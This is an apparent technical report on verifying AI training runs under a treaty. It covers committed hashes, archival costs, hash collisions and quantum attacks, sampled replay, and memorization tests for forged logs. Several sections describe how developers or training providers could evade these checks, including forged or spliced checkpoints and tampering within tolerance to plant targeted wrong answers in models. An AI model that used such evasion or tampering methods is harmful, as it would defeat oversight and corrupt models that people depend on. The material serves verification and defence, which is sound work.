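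One run passed because the selected segment was only partly fake. The scientist had computed 35 of its 50 steps, which gave an error of 0.58, below that model's limit of 0.65. Limits ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 for the image classifier because its calculations were not exactly repeatable. Bit-exact software would remove the need for such generous limits.

A developer who knows that the verifier will select exactly 300 segments over the whole run can cheat freely for the last nine days if all 300 have been selected by day 60. *SciCheck* suggests selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the developer learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones. If that probability is 3 per cent, a run with 100 false segments has a 0.97^100, or 4.8 per cent, chance of escaping detection.

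After an unlucky draw, a developer could also claim that the cluster crashed, return to an earlier checkpoint and train that day again. The rules should require it to keep every selected segment, even if it later abandons that part of the run.

The published scheme doesn't force the segments to join up, so a developer could commit to segments from one run and submit the final model from another. The verifier can prevent this by checking that each segment's last digest matches the next segment's first, and that the final segment's last digest matches the submitted model. The digests are enough for this check, so it works even after the developer has deleted the checkpoints. The researchers leave the check to a full implementation, and they have not yet built the ledger either.

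In the invented run, the developer could hold a draw every day instead of every epoch. It would store 144 states a day, which take up 1.7 PB, or about $70,000 worth of hard drives. A 3 per cent draw would select about 300 segments over the whole run, and storing the full states at the start and end of each would take 7.2 PB. The developer should keep the day's states on its own disks until the draw, since AWS charges for at least 180 days of Deep Archive storage even if the customer deletes the data sooner. Archiving all 10,000 states and deleting 9,700 of them the next day would waste about $690,000.

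However, nobody can extend the sample later. If a former employee reports in 2036 that something improper happened around step 500,000, the verifier can replay those steps only if the 2026 draw selected them.

Liu and Sharma's program does its reruns during training, so it doesn't need to store training states long-term. But the largest slowdown they measured, 19 per cent, would add $32 million to the cost of the hypothetical run, more than twice the price of archiving 10,000 full states in the cloud.

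### Compressing successive checkpoints

Consecutive checkpoints are similar, so a developer can store one in full and then only the differences. The space this saves depends on how much the weights change between checkpoints. Suppose a weight of 0.02, stored in 32 bits, changes by 0.00001. Usually only the last 13 bits change, and the developer can leave out the other 19. If the developer saves checkpoints less often and the weight changes by 0.001, about 20 bits change. More frequent checkpoints therefore compress better, which offsets a little of the extra storage they need.

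The optimizer's values compress less well. Within 100 steps, new gradients replace almost all of Adam's average of recent gradients and about a tenth of its average of squared gradients. On these rough assumptions, compression might save about a third of the storage for a full training state.

The compression must be lossless, because a single altered bit changes the digest. The developer should compute the digests from the uncompressed numbers so that it can switch compression formats later. It should also store a complete state at regular intervals, such as every twentieth save, because otherwise one damaged file could make all later checkpoints unreadable. Tape makers print a compressed capacity of 75 TB on a 30 TB cartridge, but a developer should not expect to fit that much checkpoint data on one.

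Storing only 16-bit weights cuts storage far more, from 12 PB to 2 PB. A verifier could use these copies to test when the model acquired an ability or to run Choi and colleagues' memorization tests, but could not use them to replay training exactly. The developer needs to commit to the 16-bit copies separately.

### Failed and small experiments

Developers train many models they never release, including small experiments and large runs that fail. *SciCheck* lets scientists explore freely and publish a plan only for a run they want verified. The ledger then keeps every published attempt, including rejected ones. Exempting exploration suits a scientist who wants to prove one result, but it would be a loophole in a treaty because a state could label any forbidden run as exploration.

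Every job should appear in the compute log, whatever its size, because a log entry takes only a few bytes. The harder decision is how large a run must be before the developer has to keep its training states. Recording small runs costs more in proportion to their size. Epoch AI uses the rule of thumb

C = 120 P²

for a run with C operations and a model with P parameters, which assumes about 20 tokens of data per parameter. A run with a hundredth of the operations therefore has a model with a tenth of the parameters, and each state takes up ten times as much storage per operation.

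The table assumes that the developer uses as much computation on experiments as on the main run, that every experiment is exactly at the threshold, and that the developer keeps ten full states of each experiment.

| Threshold in operations | Largest exempt model | Number of experiments | Storage | Ten years in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion parameters | 120 | 1.3 PB | $160,000 |
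| 10^22 | 9 billion parameters | 12,000 | 13 PB | $1.6 million |
| 10^20 | 900 million parameters | 1.2 million | 130 PB | $16 million |

A threshold of 10^24 operations is less than 1 per cent of the invented run, or about 14 hours on the whole cluster. But it would exempt a new model trained with more computation than Chinchilla. A threshold of 10^22 would close most of this gap at moderate cost. Lower thresholds would raise the cost quickly and add only very small models.

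The threshold must include the computation used to produce the starting weights. Otherwise, the developer could split the hypothetical run into 120 jobs of 10^24 operations, each continuing from the previous one, and record none of them. It could also train the finished model on another 167 billion tokens without recording it, which is enough to change the model's behaviour considerably. The simplest rule is to record every job that starts from a recorded model, however short the job is. For a merged model, the developer should add up the computation behind all its parents.

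This rule would not cover a small new model trained on text written by a large one. The two share no weights, so the small model starts from zero and may stay below the threshold while learning much of what the large one can do. A commitment to the training data that includes which model wrote the text costs little and could apply even to exempt runs.

Failed runs should not be exempt from recording. Otherwise, the developer could declare an embarrassing run a failure and delete it. The log shows how much computation the run used before it stopped, so the developer can apply the same threshold to failed runs as to successful ones.

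### Three plans and their prices

All the plans below include the digests, the chip logs, the token sequences, the source documents as plain text and the final training state, which together take about 173 TB. The experiments are those in the threshold table.

| Plan | Training states kept | Total size | Cloud, ten years | Tape, ten years | Share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The final state | 173 TB | $21,000 | $24,000–52,000 | 0.01–0.03% |
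| Middle | About 300 segments drawn at random, 100 evenly spaced states, and experiments from 10^24 operations | 9.9 PB | $1.2 million | $1.4–3 million | 0.7–1.8% |
| Full | All 10,000 states, and experiments from 10^22 operations | 133 PB | $16 million | $19–40 million | 9–24% |

The minimum plan costs so little that its price doesn't justify refusing it. It lets a verifier search the data, compare the compute log with other evidence and confirm that a released model is the one in the record. To test the training itself, the verifier would have to repeat it from the beginning.

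The middle plan is probably best for most large runs. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, about $5 million of computing gives the verifier a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The verifier can also use the 100 evenly spaced states as starting points to investigate any part of the run that later looks suspicious, as long as exact replay is still possible.

The full plan costs more than ten times as much as the middle one. A state might still choose the full plan if a single false segment could matter under the treaty, or if it doubts that anyone can reproduce today's arithmetic exactly in ten years. The verifier could then pick any segment, including one nobody had reason to suspect during training.

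## Keeping commitments and records usable for decades

A committed record can become useless in storage in two ways. Researchers may find a weakness in the hash function, in which case the digest no longer proves which record the developer committed to. Or the developer may lose something it needs to open or test the record, such as a salt, a tape or the right kind of chip.

### Collisions and second preimages

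In a collision attack, the attacker finds any two inputs with the same digest, so a developer that wants to use a collision must prepare both versions of its record before it commits. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker starts with a fixed input and finds another with the same digest. This could let a developer change an honest record years after committing to it. Second preimages are much harder to find, as the best general method takes about 2^256 calculations for SHA-256, compared with 2^128 for a collision.

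Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, showed how to cheat on a commitment using collisions, which are different files with the same digest. They published a digest made with MD5, an older hash function, as a commitment to the name of the next president. They had prepared twelve PDF files with that digest, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. This took eleven collisions, each needing less than two days on a PlayStation 3 and an ordinary computer. The files differed in some random-looking bytes inside a hidden image. The researchers could not add a thirteenth name after publishing the digest, so they accepted the risk that somebody else would win.

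A developer with such an attack could commit to two versions of its training data, one of them without an incriminating dataset. The salt would not prevent this, because the developer chooses it. A random number from the verifier would help, like the one inspectors supply in the North Korean escrow. If every leaf's input began with this number, a developer using an attack like the one on SHA-1 would have to do the whole calculation between receiving the number and handing over the root.

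### What happened to SHA-1

SHA-1 dates from 1995 and produces a 20-byte digest. A general search for a collision takes about √(π/2) × 2^80 calculations. In 2005, a team led by Xiaoyun Wang described an attack that would need 2^69, which was still too many to carry out. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented two PDF documents with the same digest but different visible contents, found with the equivalent of 2^63.1 calculations. In a summary, Stevens, Karpman and colleagues put this at 110 graphics chips running for a year, compared with 12 million for a general search. A smartphone can find an MD5 collision in 30 seconds.

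The American standards agency, NIST, urged users to move from SHA-1 to newer functions in 2006, deprecated it for new signatures in 2011, and plans to finish withdrawing it by the end of 2030. A developer that had committed with SHA-1 in 2004 would have had twelve years between the first public warning and the first public collision, but users of SHA-256 might get less notice.

Altering an honest record from 2004 would take a second preimage, which the 2017 SHA-1 collision did not provide. Nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack even on MD5. NIST's policy reflects the difference between the two kinds of attack. In 2015, NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures and timestamps but still allowed them to use it to verify old signatures (NIST, 2022).

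A verifier also has to ask whether the developer could have known about an attack on the hash function before the public did. Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, spread by posing as a Windows update. Its makers used an MD5 collision to obtain a valid Microsoft signature. Fillinger and Stevens report in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that the attack differed from those in the public literature. If somebody publishes a SHA-256 collision in 2034, a small company's commitment from 2026 would probably remain convincing, but one from a state with a large codebreaking agency would be more doubtful.

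The record itself may contain evidence of cheating. *Counter-cryptanalysis*, by Stevens, describes a way to test a single file for signs of a collision attack. Known attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 use only a small number of differences between the two colliding files. For each difference, the test reconstructs the relevant part of the missing file and checks whether the two would collide. The test takes about 15 times as long as hashing the file for SHA-1, and 224 times as long for MD5. It exposed the collision attack behind the Flame malware, even though that attack was an unpublished variant. It could still miss an attack that used unknown differences, so a clean result would reduce a verifier's suspicion but not remove it.

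### Quantum computers

A quantum computer could search for second preimages of SHA-256 in about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256. At a billion steps a second, this would still take about 10^22 years. In theory, a quantum method could find collisions in about 2^85 steps, but it would also need about 2^85 units of memory, so an ordinary search may need fewer resources overall. SHA-256 loses some of its safety margin but remains usable. A cautious developer could choose SHA-512, which has 64-byte digests.

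Pedersen commitments, which can hide the totals in a compute log, are much more vulnerable. To commit to a number m, the developer draws a secret random number r and computes

C = gᵐ hʳ

where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group. There is some number x for which h = gˣ, but nobody should know it. Since C = g^(m + xr), every other number m′ has a matching r′ that gives the same C:

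r′ = r + (m − m′)/x

The arithmetic is modulo q, the number of elements in the group. For example, let q = 11 and x = 3. The developer commits to m = 5 with r = 4, which gives C = g^17 = g^6. The values m′ = 2 and r′ = 5 also give g^17. An outsider learns nothing about m from C, even with unlimited computing power, because every possible m has some r that gives the same C. But anyone who knows x can open the commitment to any number.

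A quantum computer could calculate x from g and h. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* estimates that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do this in a few minutes for the groups that most cryptocurrencies use. The earlier estimate was about 20 times as many qubits. Google's best processor has 105, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, but the researchers warn against assuming that progress will be gradual. The public also may not see how close an attacker is, since PostQuantum reports that Google's team withheld the circuits for its attack.

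Unlike a hash collision, this attack works on commitments that were honest when the developer made them. A developer that learned x in 2035 could change any hidden total from 2026. *Switch Commitments* (Ruffing and Malavolta, 2017) proposes recording a second value, gʳ, alongside C, which determines r and so leaves only one m that fits C. Users can rely on the faster Pedersen checks at first and switch to stricter ones when doubts arise. But a quantum computer could calculate r from gʳ and then find m. The *Switch Commitments* page in the documentation of Grin, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, points out that perfect binding is needed only once somebody breaks the scheme, while hiding must last for ever. A developer, however, needs hiding only until the secret loses its value.

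The developer could instead hand over a salted digest, H(s ‖ m ‖ r), with each Pedersen commitment. The developer would then also have to break the hash function to change m. The salt s must be a new secret number, because if the developer hashed only m and r, an attacker with a quantum computer could guess m, calculate the r that fits the commitment C, and confirm the guess with the digest.

Most digital signatures in use today depend on mathematical problems that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve. An attacker who can calculate a signing key from public information can write a false compute log and sign it as if a chip had produced it in 2026. The false log will not match a digest that the verifier received in 2026, so the developer should hash signed logs into its commitment promptly. For new logs, the developer can use signatures designed to resist quantum computers. According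 to SecurityWeek, Google has brought forward its own move to quantum-resistant methods.

### Using two hash functions

A developer can guard against a broken hash function by using two. It can hand over both digests side by side, or it can put one inside the other. The two arrangements give different guarantees:

| Commitment | Binding holds if | Hiding holds if |
|---|---|---|
| H₁(r₁ ‖ m) and H₂(r₂ ‖ m) | Either function resists collisions | Both functions hide their inputs |
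| H₁(r₁ ‖ H₂(r₂ ‖ m)) | Both functions resist collisions | Either function hides its input |

If a commitment contains digests of the same record from two hash functions, a cheating developer needs two records that collide under both. But an outsider trying to learn about the record can attack whichever digest leaks more. Each digest needs its own salt, because two functions that each hide a record on their own might reveal something about it when they share a salt.

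Storing digests from two hash functions side by side is the better choice for a record that must stay binding for decades. The functions should have different designs, so that one discovery is unlikely to break both. MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 belong to the same family. SHA-3 has a different design and came out of a competition that NIST began after the 2005 attack, so SHA-256 and SHA3-256 make a sensible pair. For the invented run, a second set of leaf digests would add only about $95 to the cost of ten years of storage in the archival cloud.

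### Recommitting before the old function fails

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) is an archiving standard for proofs that must outlast the cryptography behind them. It was designed for documents such as signed contracts, some of which archives must keep for 30 years or more. It uses a Merkle tree whose root carries a timestamp, a signed statement from an outside authority that the root existed at a certain time.

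If only the timestamp's signature is becoming weak, the archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one for it. If the tree's hash function is becoming weak, the archive has to hash all the data again with a new function N. Hashing only the old root R with N would prove that R existed, but the link between R and the data would still depend on the old function. A developer that later found a second preimage under the old function could replace a document without changing R or N(R).

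The archive therefore builds a new tree in which the leaf for item i is

N( N(dᵢ) ‖ N(eᵢ) )

where dᵢ is the item and eᵢ is all the earlier evidence about it, including its old inclusion proof and timestamp. An AI developer should include a salt in dᵢ. It then gives the new root to the verifier or another outside party, who dates it. When the developer opens the item years later, the same data must match the old root, dated 2026, and the new one, dated before the old function failed.

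Renewal has to come before the old hash function is broken, because a developer that can break it could alter the data and then commit to the altered version. IETF's *EP Evidence Records* (2026), a draft that applies the same method to digital receipts, notes that a renewal record does not show whether the renewal came before the break. The developer and the verifier should therefore agree on a trigger for renewal, such as the first published attack that needs fewer calculations than a brute-force search. This rule would have required renewing SHA-1 commitments in 2005.

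Recommitting would not expose a collision that the developer had prepared in 2026. The developer would have to choose one of its two versions, but could choose the false one. The verifier also cannot tell from the new root alone whether it covers the same secret data as the old one. It can check a few random leaves against both roots, and the rules should treat any item that matches only one root as a failed check.

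One server hashing 1.2 GB a second would need about 95 days to process the 9.9 PB in the middle storage plan, and ten servers would need less than ten days. A developer can't rehash a training state that it has deleted, so the new tree can cover only that state's old digest. The link between the digest and any surviving copy still depends on the old hash function's resistance to second preimages.

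Software for these renewals exists, such as Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*. But Fischer (2023) reported in *RFC Errata* that the standard did not clearly specify the order in which to join the two digests during rehashing. Two programs that follow the standard could therefore compute different roots from the same data.

### Losing salts and keys

If the developer derived all its salts from a key K, it can protect K by splitting it into shares. Suppose K is 7. The developer draws the line y = 7 + 4x and gives three people the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. With only one point, K could still be anything. Real schemes use much larger numbers, calculate with remainders after division, and use curves instead of lines to require three or more shares.

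Sharing K with outsiders also makes it harder for the developer to lose K on purpose. But if enough of the outsiders work together, they can recover K and use it to test guesses at the data. And if the developer ever needs to destroy K to erase a document, it has to make them destroy their shares too.

A developer might encrypt its record before sending it to an outside archive, which adds another key it could lose. If it commits to the encrypted files, Gondrom and colleagues warn that it can't move to a stronger cipher without losing the proof, because the commitment only matches the original encrypted bytes. With some ciphers, the developer could also choose a different key that decrypts the same file into different data. It is safer to commit to the unencrypted record and treat the encrypted copies as ordinary backups.

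### Damaged files

The letters h and H differ in a single bit in a computer's memory, but their effect on a digest is total:

```
SHA-256("hello") = 2cf24dba5fb0a30e...
SHA-256("Hello") = 185f8db32271fe25...
```

A single flipped bit in a 12 TB training state would hardly affect the model, but a digest of the whole state would no longer match. If each 4 MB tile has its own leaf in a hash tree, only one of the 2.9 million tiles fails, and the verifier can confirm that the others are intact.

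Small leaves can also make it possible to repair a single flipped bit. A tile has about 34 million bits, so the developer can flip each one in turn and hash the result until the digest matches. At 28.5 GB a second, the fastest hashing speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, this would take at most 82 minutes. Finding two flipped bits this way could take about 2,600 years, and finding one in an undivided 12 TB file could take over a billion years.

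Storage devices often lose larger pieces of data. Makers of large hard drives commonly specify up to one unreadable sector, typically 4 KB, for every 10^15 bits read. At that rate, reading 12 PB once could produce nearly 100 unreadable sectors. Tapes and drives also fail completely.

Error-correcting codes protect against such losses with less storage than full copies. In the simplest version, the developer stores three blocks A, B and C and a fourth block

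P = A ⊕ B ⊕ C

in which each bit records whether the number of ones at that position is odd or even. If B is lost, A ⊕ C ⊕ P restores it. Stronger codes can turn ten blocks into fourteen, any ten of which restore the original. Suppose each stored block has a 1 per cent chance of being lost. With two full copies of the ten blocks, the chance of losing some data is about 0.1 per cent. With the fourteen coded blocks, it is about one in five million, and the developer stores 30 per cent less. These figures assume that losses are independent, so the blocks should be in different buildings and on different batches of media.

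The developer should regularly check every file against its leaf digest and repair damage while enough good blocks remain. It should also copy the archive to new media before the old drives become unavailable, because new tape drives usually read only one or two earlier generations of tape.

### Old formats and missing chips

A file can survive intact and still be unreadable, so the developer should store a plain-text description of each format, the source code of a simple program that reads it, and a small example with the correct digest. Anyone who has to rewrite the program in 2046 can test the new version on the example. If the developer converts files to a newer format, it must also keep the originals.

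Chips are harder to preserve. The developer could store some of the original chips for exact replays. In the invented run, 256 chips with 80 GB of memory each could hold the 12 TB training state. They could replay a 100-step segment in about 33 hours if they ran as efficiently as the full cluster. At $30,000 each, they would cost $7.7 million new. Some might not work after ten years in a warehouse.

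Engineers could also write an emulator, a program that imitates the old chip on newer hardware. The emulator would have to round every result exactly as the old chip does, but chipmakers do not publish all the details of their rounding. While the old chips still work, the developer can run a large set of test calculations and commit to the exact results, which engineers could later use to check an emulator's accuracy. Whenever the developer replaces its hardware, it can also replay some segments on both the old and the new chips. The measured differences would help a verifier decide how much mismatch to allow in an inexact replay.

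The safest course is to do some replays early. A verifier that has checked 300 random segments by 2028 no longer needs 2026 chips for that evidence, but it would still need them to investigate any later suspicion.

### Accident or destruction of evidence

When a developer fails to produce part of its record, the verifier has to decide whether to believe that an accident destroyed it. The verifier can learn very little from a single missing segment, but can learn more from the pattern of losses. Suppose accidents have destroyed 10 of 10,000 segments. If the verifier selects 300 at random, the selection will probably include at most one of the destroyed segments. It will include three or more only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so three missing segments would suggest that the developer deleted them after learning of the selection.

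If the developer reports damage every year, a loss it reports before the verifier asks for the file is more believable than one it discovers a week after the request. During the storage period, an inspector could hash randomly chosen files on a computer inside the developer's building and check them against the root, without taking any data out. If copies are kept at independent sites and all of them vanish, an innocent explanation is less likely.

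A missing record does not prove that anyone intended to hide it. In American federal civil cases, a court may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. Two rival states may have no court that both accept, and if they wait until a record is missing to argue about the rule, each will already know which answer it wants. They should therefore agree beforehand on what to infer from a missing record.

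The table compares three possible rules for a verifier that selects 300 of 10,000 segments. The honest developer has lost 10 segments by accident. The dishonest one has 100 false segments and claims to have lost any that would expose it, as far as the rule allows.

| Rule for missing segments | Honest developer fails | Dishonest developer escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Every missing segment counts as false | 26% | 5% |
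| The verifier excuses up to two | 0.3% | 42% |
| The verifier excuses up to 20 that the developer reported before the selection | Almost never | 9% |

The third rule works best because the developer has to report losses before it knows which segments the verifier will choose. An honest developer must check its archive often enough to notice damage in time to report it. A dishonest developer can still report 20 of its false segments as lost, so the rules should also require that segments reported lost be recomputed from the last surviving state wherever exact replay is possible.

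The parties need similar rules for lost salts, documents the developer had to erase by law, and chips that no longer work. For example, they could require the developer to keep a working replay system for ten years and give notice before retiring it, so the verifier can request any last exact replays.

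## Opening the record and testing whether it is true

Suppose the developer of the invented run kept all 10,000 committed training states, and in 2036 a treaty requires it to open the record. The verifier has the digest it received in 2026 and enough money to replay about 300 segments. It would proceed in this order:

1. Confirm that the record matches the old digest.
2. Draw a random sample of segments.
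3. Ask the developer for the files.
4. Check the inclusion proofs.
5. Replay the sampled segments.
6. Test the whole run for signs of invention.
7. Compare the run with the compute log.

The hash checks come first because they take little compute and there is no point in replaying files that the developer never committed to. An honest developer can fail at any step, so the verifier needs to know the possible innocent causes.

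### Confirming the digest

The developer hands over the roots of its data, checkpoint and log trees with their salts. The verifier hashes them and compares the result with the digest from 2026, and with any later digest the developer made using a newer hash function. The verifier also checks that the developer's released model is the final one in the record.

If the digests don't match, the developer may have used the wrong salt or joined the roots in the wrong order. The verifier can let the developer try again any number of times, because nobody can construct a false record that matches the digest. A match on the fiftieth attempt is as convincing as a match on the first. The verifier should also compare its digest with other copies, in case its own is damaged. If everything matches except the released model, the developer may have compressed the model or trained it further after the last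 checkpoint, and should open the record of that work too.

Xu and colleagues list four checks for their training ledger. The dataset's root must match the document identifiers, and the hash chain must lead to the recorded final digest. The first and last commitments must match the initial and finished models, and the test scores must agree with the ledger's entries. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not show that the developer trained the model correctly.

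### Drawing the sample

As in *SciCheck*, the sample must depend on a random number that did not exist when the developer made its commitment. *OVIG* computes a seed for the draw as

seed = H( "audit" ‖ R_model ‖ R_states ‖ ρ )

where R_model and R_states are the roots of the final model and the training states, and ρ is a public random number that appears after the developer has posted both roots. The verifier can then turn H(seed ‖ 1), H(seed ‖ 2) and so on into segment numbers between 1 and 10,000. The developer can repeat the calculation, so it knows that the verifier did not pick the segments with the most valuable secrets.

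In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang add a safeguard for checks during training. The auditor signs the end of the record before revealing its seed, which fixes the record's contents at that moment.

A draw fails if one side could have predicted or influenced it. Suppose each government contributes a secret number, and one refuses to reveal its number after seeing the other's. It may be trying to escape an unlucky draw, or its communications may have broken down. The two sides can avoid this by agreeing beforehand to use the number a public random-number service publishes at noon on a certain day.

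The verifier can add segments it has reason to suspect, but should count them separately, because the sampling arithmetic applies only to randomly chosen segments. If the developer kept only a sample of its states, the draw took place in 2026 and the verifier can use only those segments.

### Requesting and checking the files

For each segment, the verifier needs the training states at the start and end, the token sequences, the salts and the inclusion proofs. In the invented run, the two states take up 24 TB and the tokens for 100 steps 8 GB. The verifier also needs the code, settings and machine details. If a file is missing, the agreed rules for lost files apply.

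The verifier then hashes every tile and every sequence and follows the proofs up to the root. The pattern of failures helps explain them. A few failed tiles scattered at random suggest damaged storage. If every tile in a state fails, the developer probably used the wrong format or salts. If the only failures are in documents about chemical weapons, an accident is much less likely.

The verifier must also check that each segment starts from the state where the previous one ended. *OVIG* ensures this by committing to a single ordered list of states, so consecutive segments share the state between them.

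If the developer derived its random seed from the dataset, the verifier recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights and the data order. A mismatch is strong evidence of a false record, but an honest record can also fail this check if the random-number generator gives different results on the verifier's chips or if the run started from an older model. If the run started from an older model, the developer should open that model's record too.

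### Replaying the sampled segments

A verifier could replay the entire run, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the trainer logs checkpoints and the batches used between them, and the verifier reruns only some of the steps. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed it for a company that finds a stolen copy of its model and wants to prove that it did the original training, and for a company that pays outsiders to do part of its training and wants to know that they did the work.

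*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition that a valid log must meet at every recorded step:

d( θᵢ₊₁ , g(θᵢ, xᵢ) ) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ and θᵢ₊₁ are successive sets of weights in the log, xᵢ is the data used between them, and g is the training procedure. The distance between the logged result and the replayed one is measured by d, and ε is the largest distance the verifier will accept. A common choice for d is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

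A fixed tolerance is awkward because weights usually move much further early in training than near the end. Choi and colleagues therefore use a relative error, as *SciCheck* does, but divide by the average of the two movements:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ )

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the committed weights at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵᵢ is the verifier's result. If Wᵢ and Ŵᵢ are each 5 units from Wᵢ₋₁ and 0.01 units from each other, the error is 0.2 per cent.

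### Why forged logs could pass

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as honest training. This might deter a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training, but not a state that wants to hide what it trained on and can afford to pay for both the training and the forgery.

Later researchers also found forgeries that took less compute and still passed the check. In some, the forger uses crafted data or chosen starting weights, which a dataset-derived seed is meant to prevent. In others, according to Choi and colleagues, the forger fakes only a modest share of the checkpoints and relies on the verifier to miss them. To find these, the verifier needs a larger sample or a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

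A dishonest training provider can also exploit the verifier's tolerance. *OVIG* simulates a provider that pushes a model towards a chosen wrong answer as strongly as the verifier's check allows. The table shows how often this succeeded when the check measured only the distance between weights.

| Steps in each segment | BERT-large (text) | Qwen3-4B (text) | ResNet-152 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
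| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Honest replays can drift further apart over a long segment, so the verifier has to accept larger distances, which an attacker can exploit.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG*'s own check, which compares gradients, stopped all of these attacks at every segment length. Training software often limits or scales down its updates, which can make tampering harder to see in the weights. A single distance can also hide a change that affects only a few weights, so the check sorts the gradient differences by size and compares them with the honest limits at 23 points, from smallest to largest. For Qwen3-4B, comparing only a random 200,000 of the 24.9 million gradient values was 207 times faster, with almost no loss of accuracy.

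The researchers also tried four simpler kinds of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. The check caught every case. Ordinary performance tests would have done little to detect the targeted attack. In one experiment, the attacker changed all ten targeted answers in Qwen3-4B, while the model's overall accuracy changed by only 0.024 percentage points.

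These results apply only to segments that the verifier opens. In most of the tests on Qwen3-4B, the researchers trained about 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters. They also excluded attacks aimed directly at the optimizer's values.

*OVIG* also requires the training provider to pay a deposit, which it loses if a sampled segment fails. The deposit must be larger when fewer segments are checked, because a cheat is less likely to be caught. In an example with a million steps, the deposit was about $490 when 5 per cent of the segments were checked and about $2,400 when 1 per cent were. Such a deposit could deter a company, but a state might value a secret model more than any sum it could agree to put at risk.

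### When an honest replay fails

If each of 300 honest segments independently had a 0.433 per cent chance of failing, the highest rate in *OVIG*'s main test, the developer would have a 73 per cent chance of failing at least once. The researchers tripled the limits for their attack tests, and no honest segment failed in the tests of the four simpler kinds of cheating. But limits measured on one dataset and then tripled still rejected 1.1 per cent of honest segments from another. The verifier should therefore use limits measured on data similar to the developer's and not treat one failed replay as proof of cheating.

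Choi and colleagues suggest replaying a failed segment several times. If the verifier's results are close to each other but far from the committed weights, random rounding probably doesn't explain the failure. A wrong driver or a missing setting still could, but it would probably affect neighbouring segments too. If only one segment fails, the verifier should check that segment's data and any crashes or manual changes in the log.

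The developer should be able to explain the failure, but only by pointing to software, settings and events that it committed to in 2026. If it could propose new ones in 2036, it could keep changing its explanation until the numbers matched.

### Testing whether the model remembers its data

Replaying 300 of 10,000 segments leaves 97 per cent of the run unchecked. Choi and colleagues developed cheaper tests that can cover every segment. The tests rely on a model's tendency to fit the data it has just seen better than similar data it has never seen, an advantage that fades as training continues. They measure this memorization of a passage d by a model with weights W as

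M(d, W) = average error on unseen passages − error on d

Suppose that at checkpoint 7 the average error on unseen text is 3.20 and the error on a passage from segment 7 is 3.12, so M is 0.08. If M was 0.01 for the same passage at checkpoint 6, it rose by 0.07 during the segment in which the developer claims to have used the passage. One passage is weak evidence because individual errors vary a lot, but an average over many passages is informative.

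Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, just under one pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of the 18,000-step run. On average, the model's memorization of the data from each 1,000-step segment was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million.

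The pattern allows a simple test of the data order. The verifier finds the median rise in M for passages from the whole dataset, then picks 100 passages from the segment the developer says it has just used. If the developer's claim is false, about 50 of them should be above the median, and the probability of 65 or more is about 0.2 per cent.

### Joined, interpolated and thinned-out runs

Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of false record with GPT-2. In one, they joined the first nine checkpoints of one run to the later part of another, as a developer might to hide the data behind the second run. The weights changed much more at the join than between ordinary checkpoints. Memorization also stopped abruptly there, because the second model had not recently trained on the data that the record listed before the join. They used all the data when plotting this effect, to make it clear.

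A developer might hide such a jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints that blend the two models. Choi and colleagues showed that the developer could choose blends whose error on unseen text looked normal. But a test on only 1 per cent of the data revealed that the blended models had not memorized the data listed for their segments.

A developer might also claim to have used more data than it really did, for example to exaggerate its safety training. To test for this, the verifier looks at the rise in M for unseen passages and finds the value that 10 per cent of them fall below. If the developer used all the data in a segment, far fewer of the segment's passages should fall below that value, say 1 per cent. If it skipped half the data at random, the skipped half behaves like unseen text, and the share becomes

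0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%.

Dividing by 10 per cent gives 55 per cent, an upper limit on the share of data that the developer skipped. Choi and colleagues removed 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's data, and testing 1 per cent of the data consistently distinguished these cases from honest training. The verifier should use high results to choose segments for replay, not as proof that data are missing, because the test gives only an upper limit.

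### Undeclared additions

Added data are harder to find because the verifier does not know which passages to test. Liu and Sharma note that statistical methods can usually show only that a developer used certain data, not that it left other data out.

When Choi and colleagues added 50 per cent more web text to one segment, the memorization test detected nothing, but the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments. Adding only 5 per cent more data had a similar effect when the additions were computer code, which differs from the declared web text. The verifier can then replay the segment to confirm the discrepancy. The verifier should also replay some ordinary-looking segments to learn how far the weights normally move, because no segment would stand out if the developer had added data to all of them.

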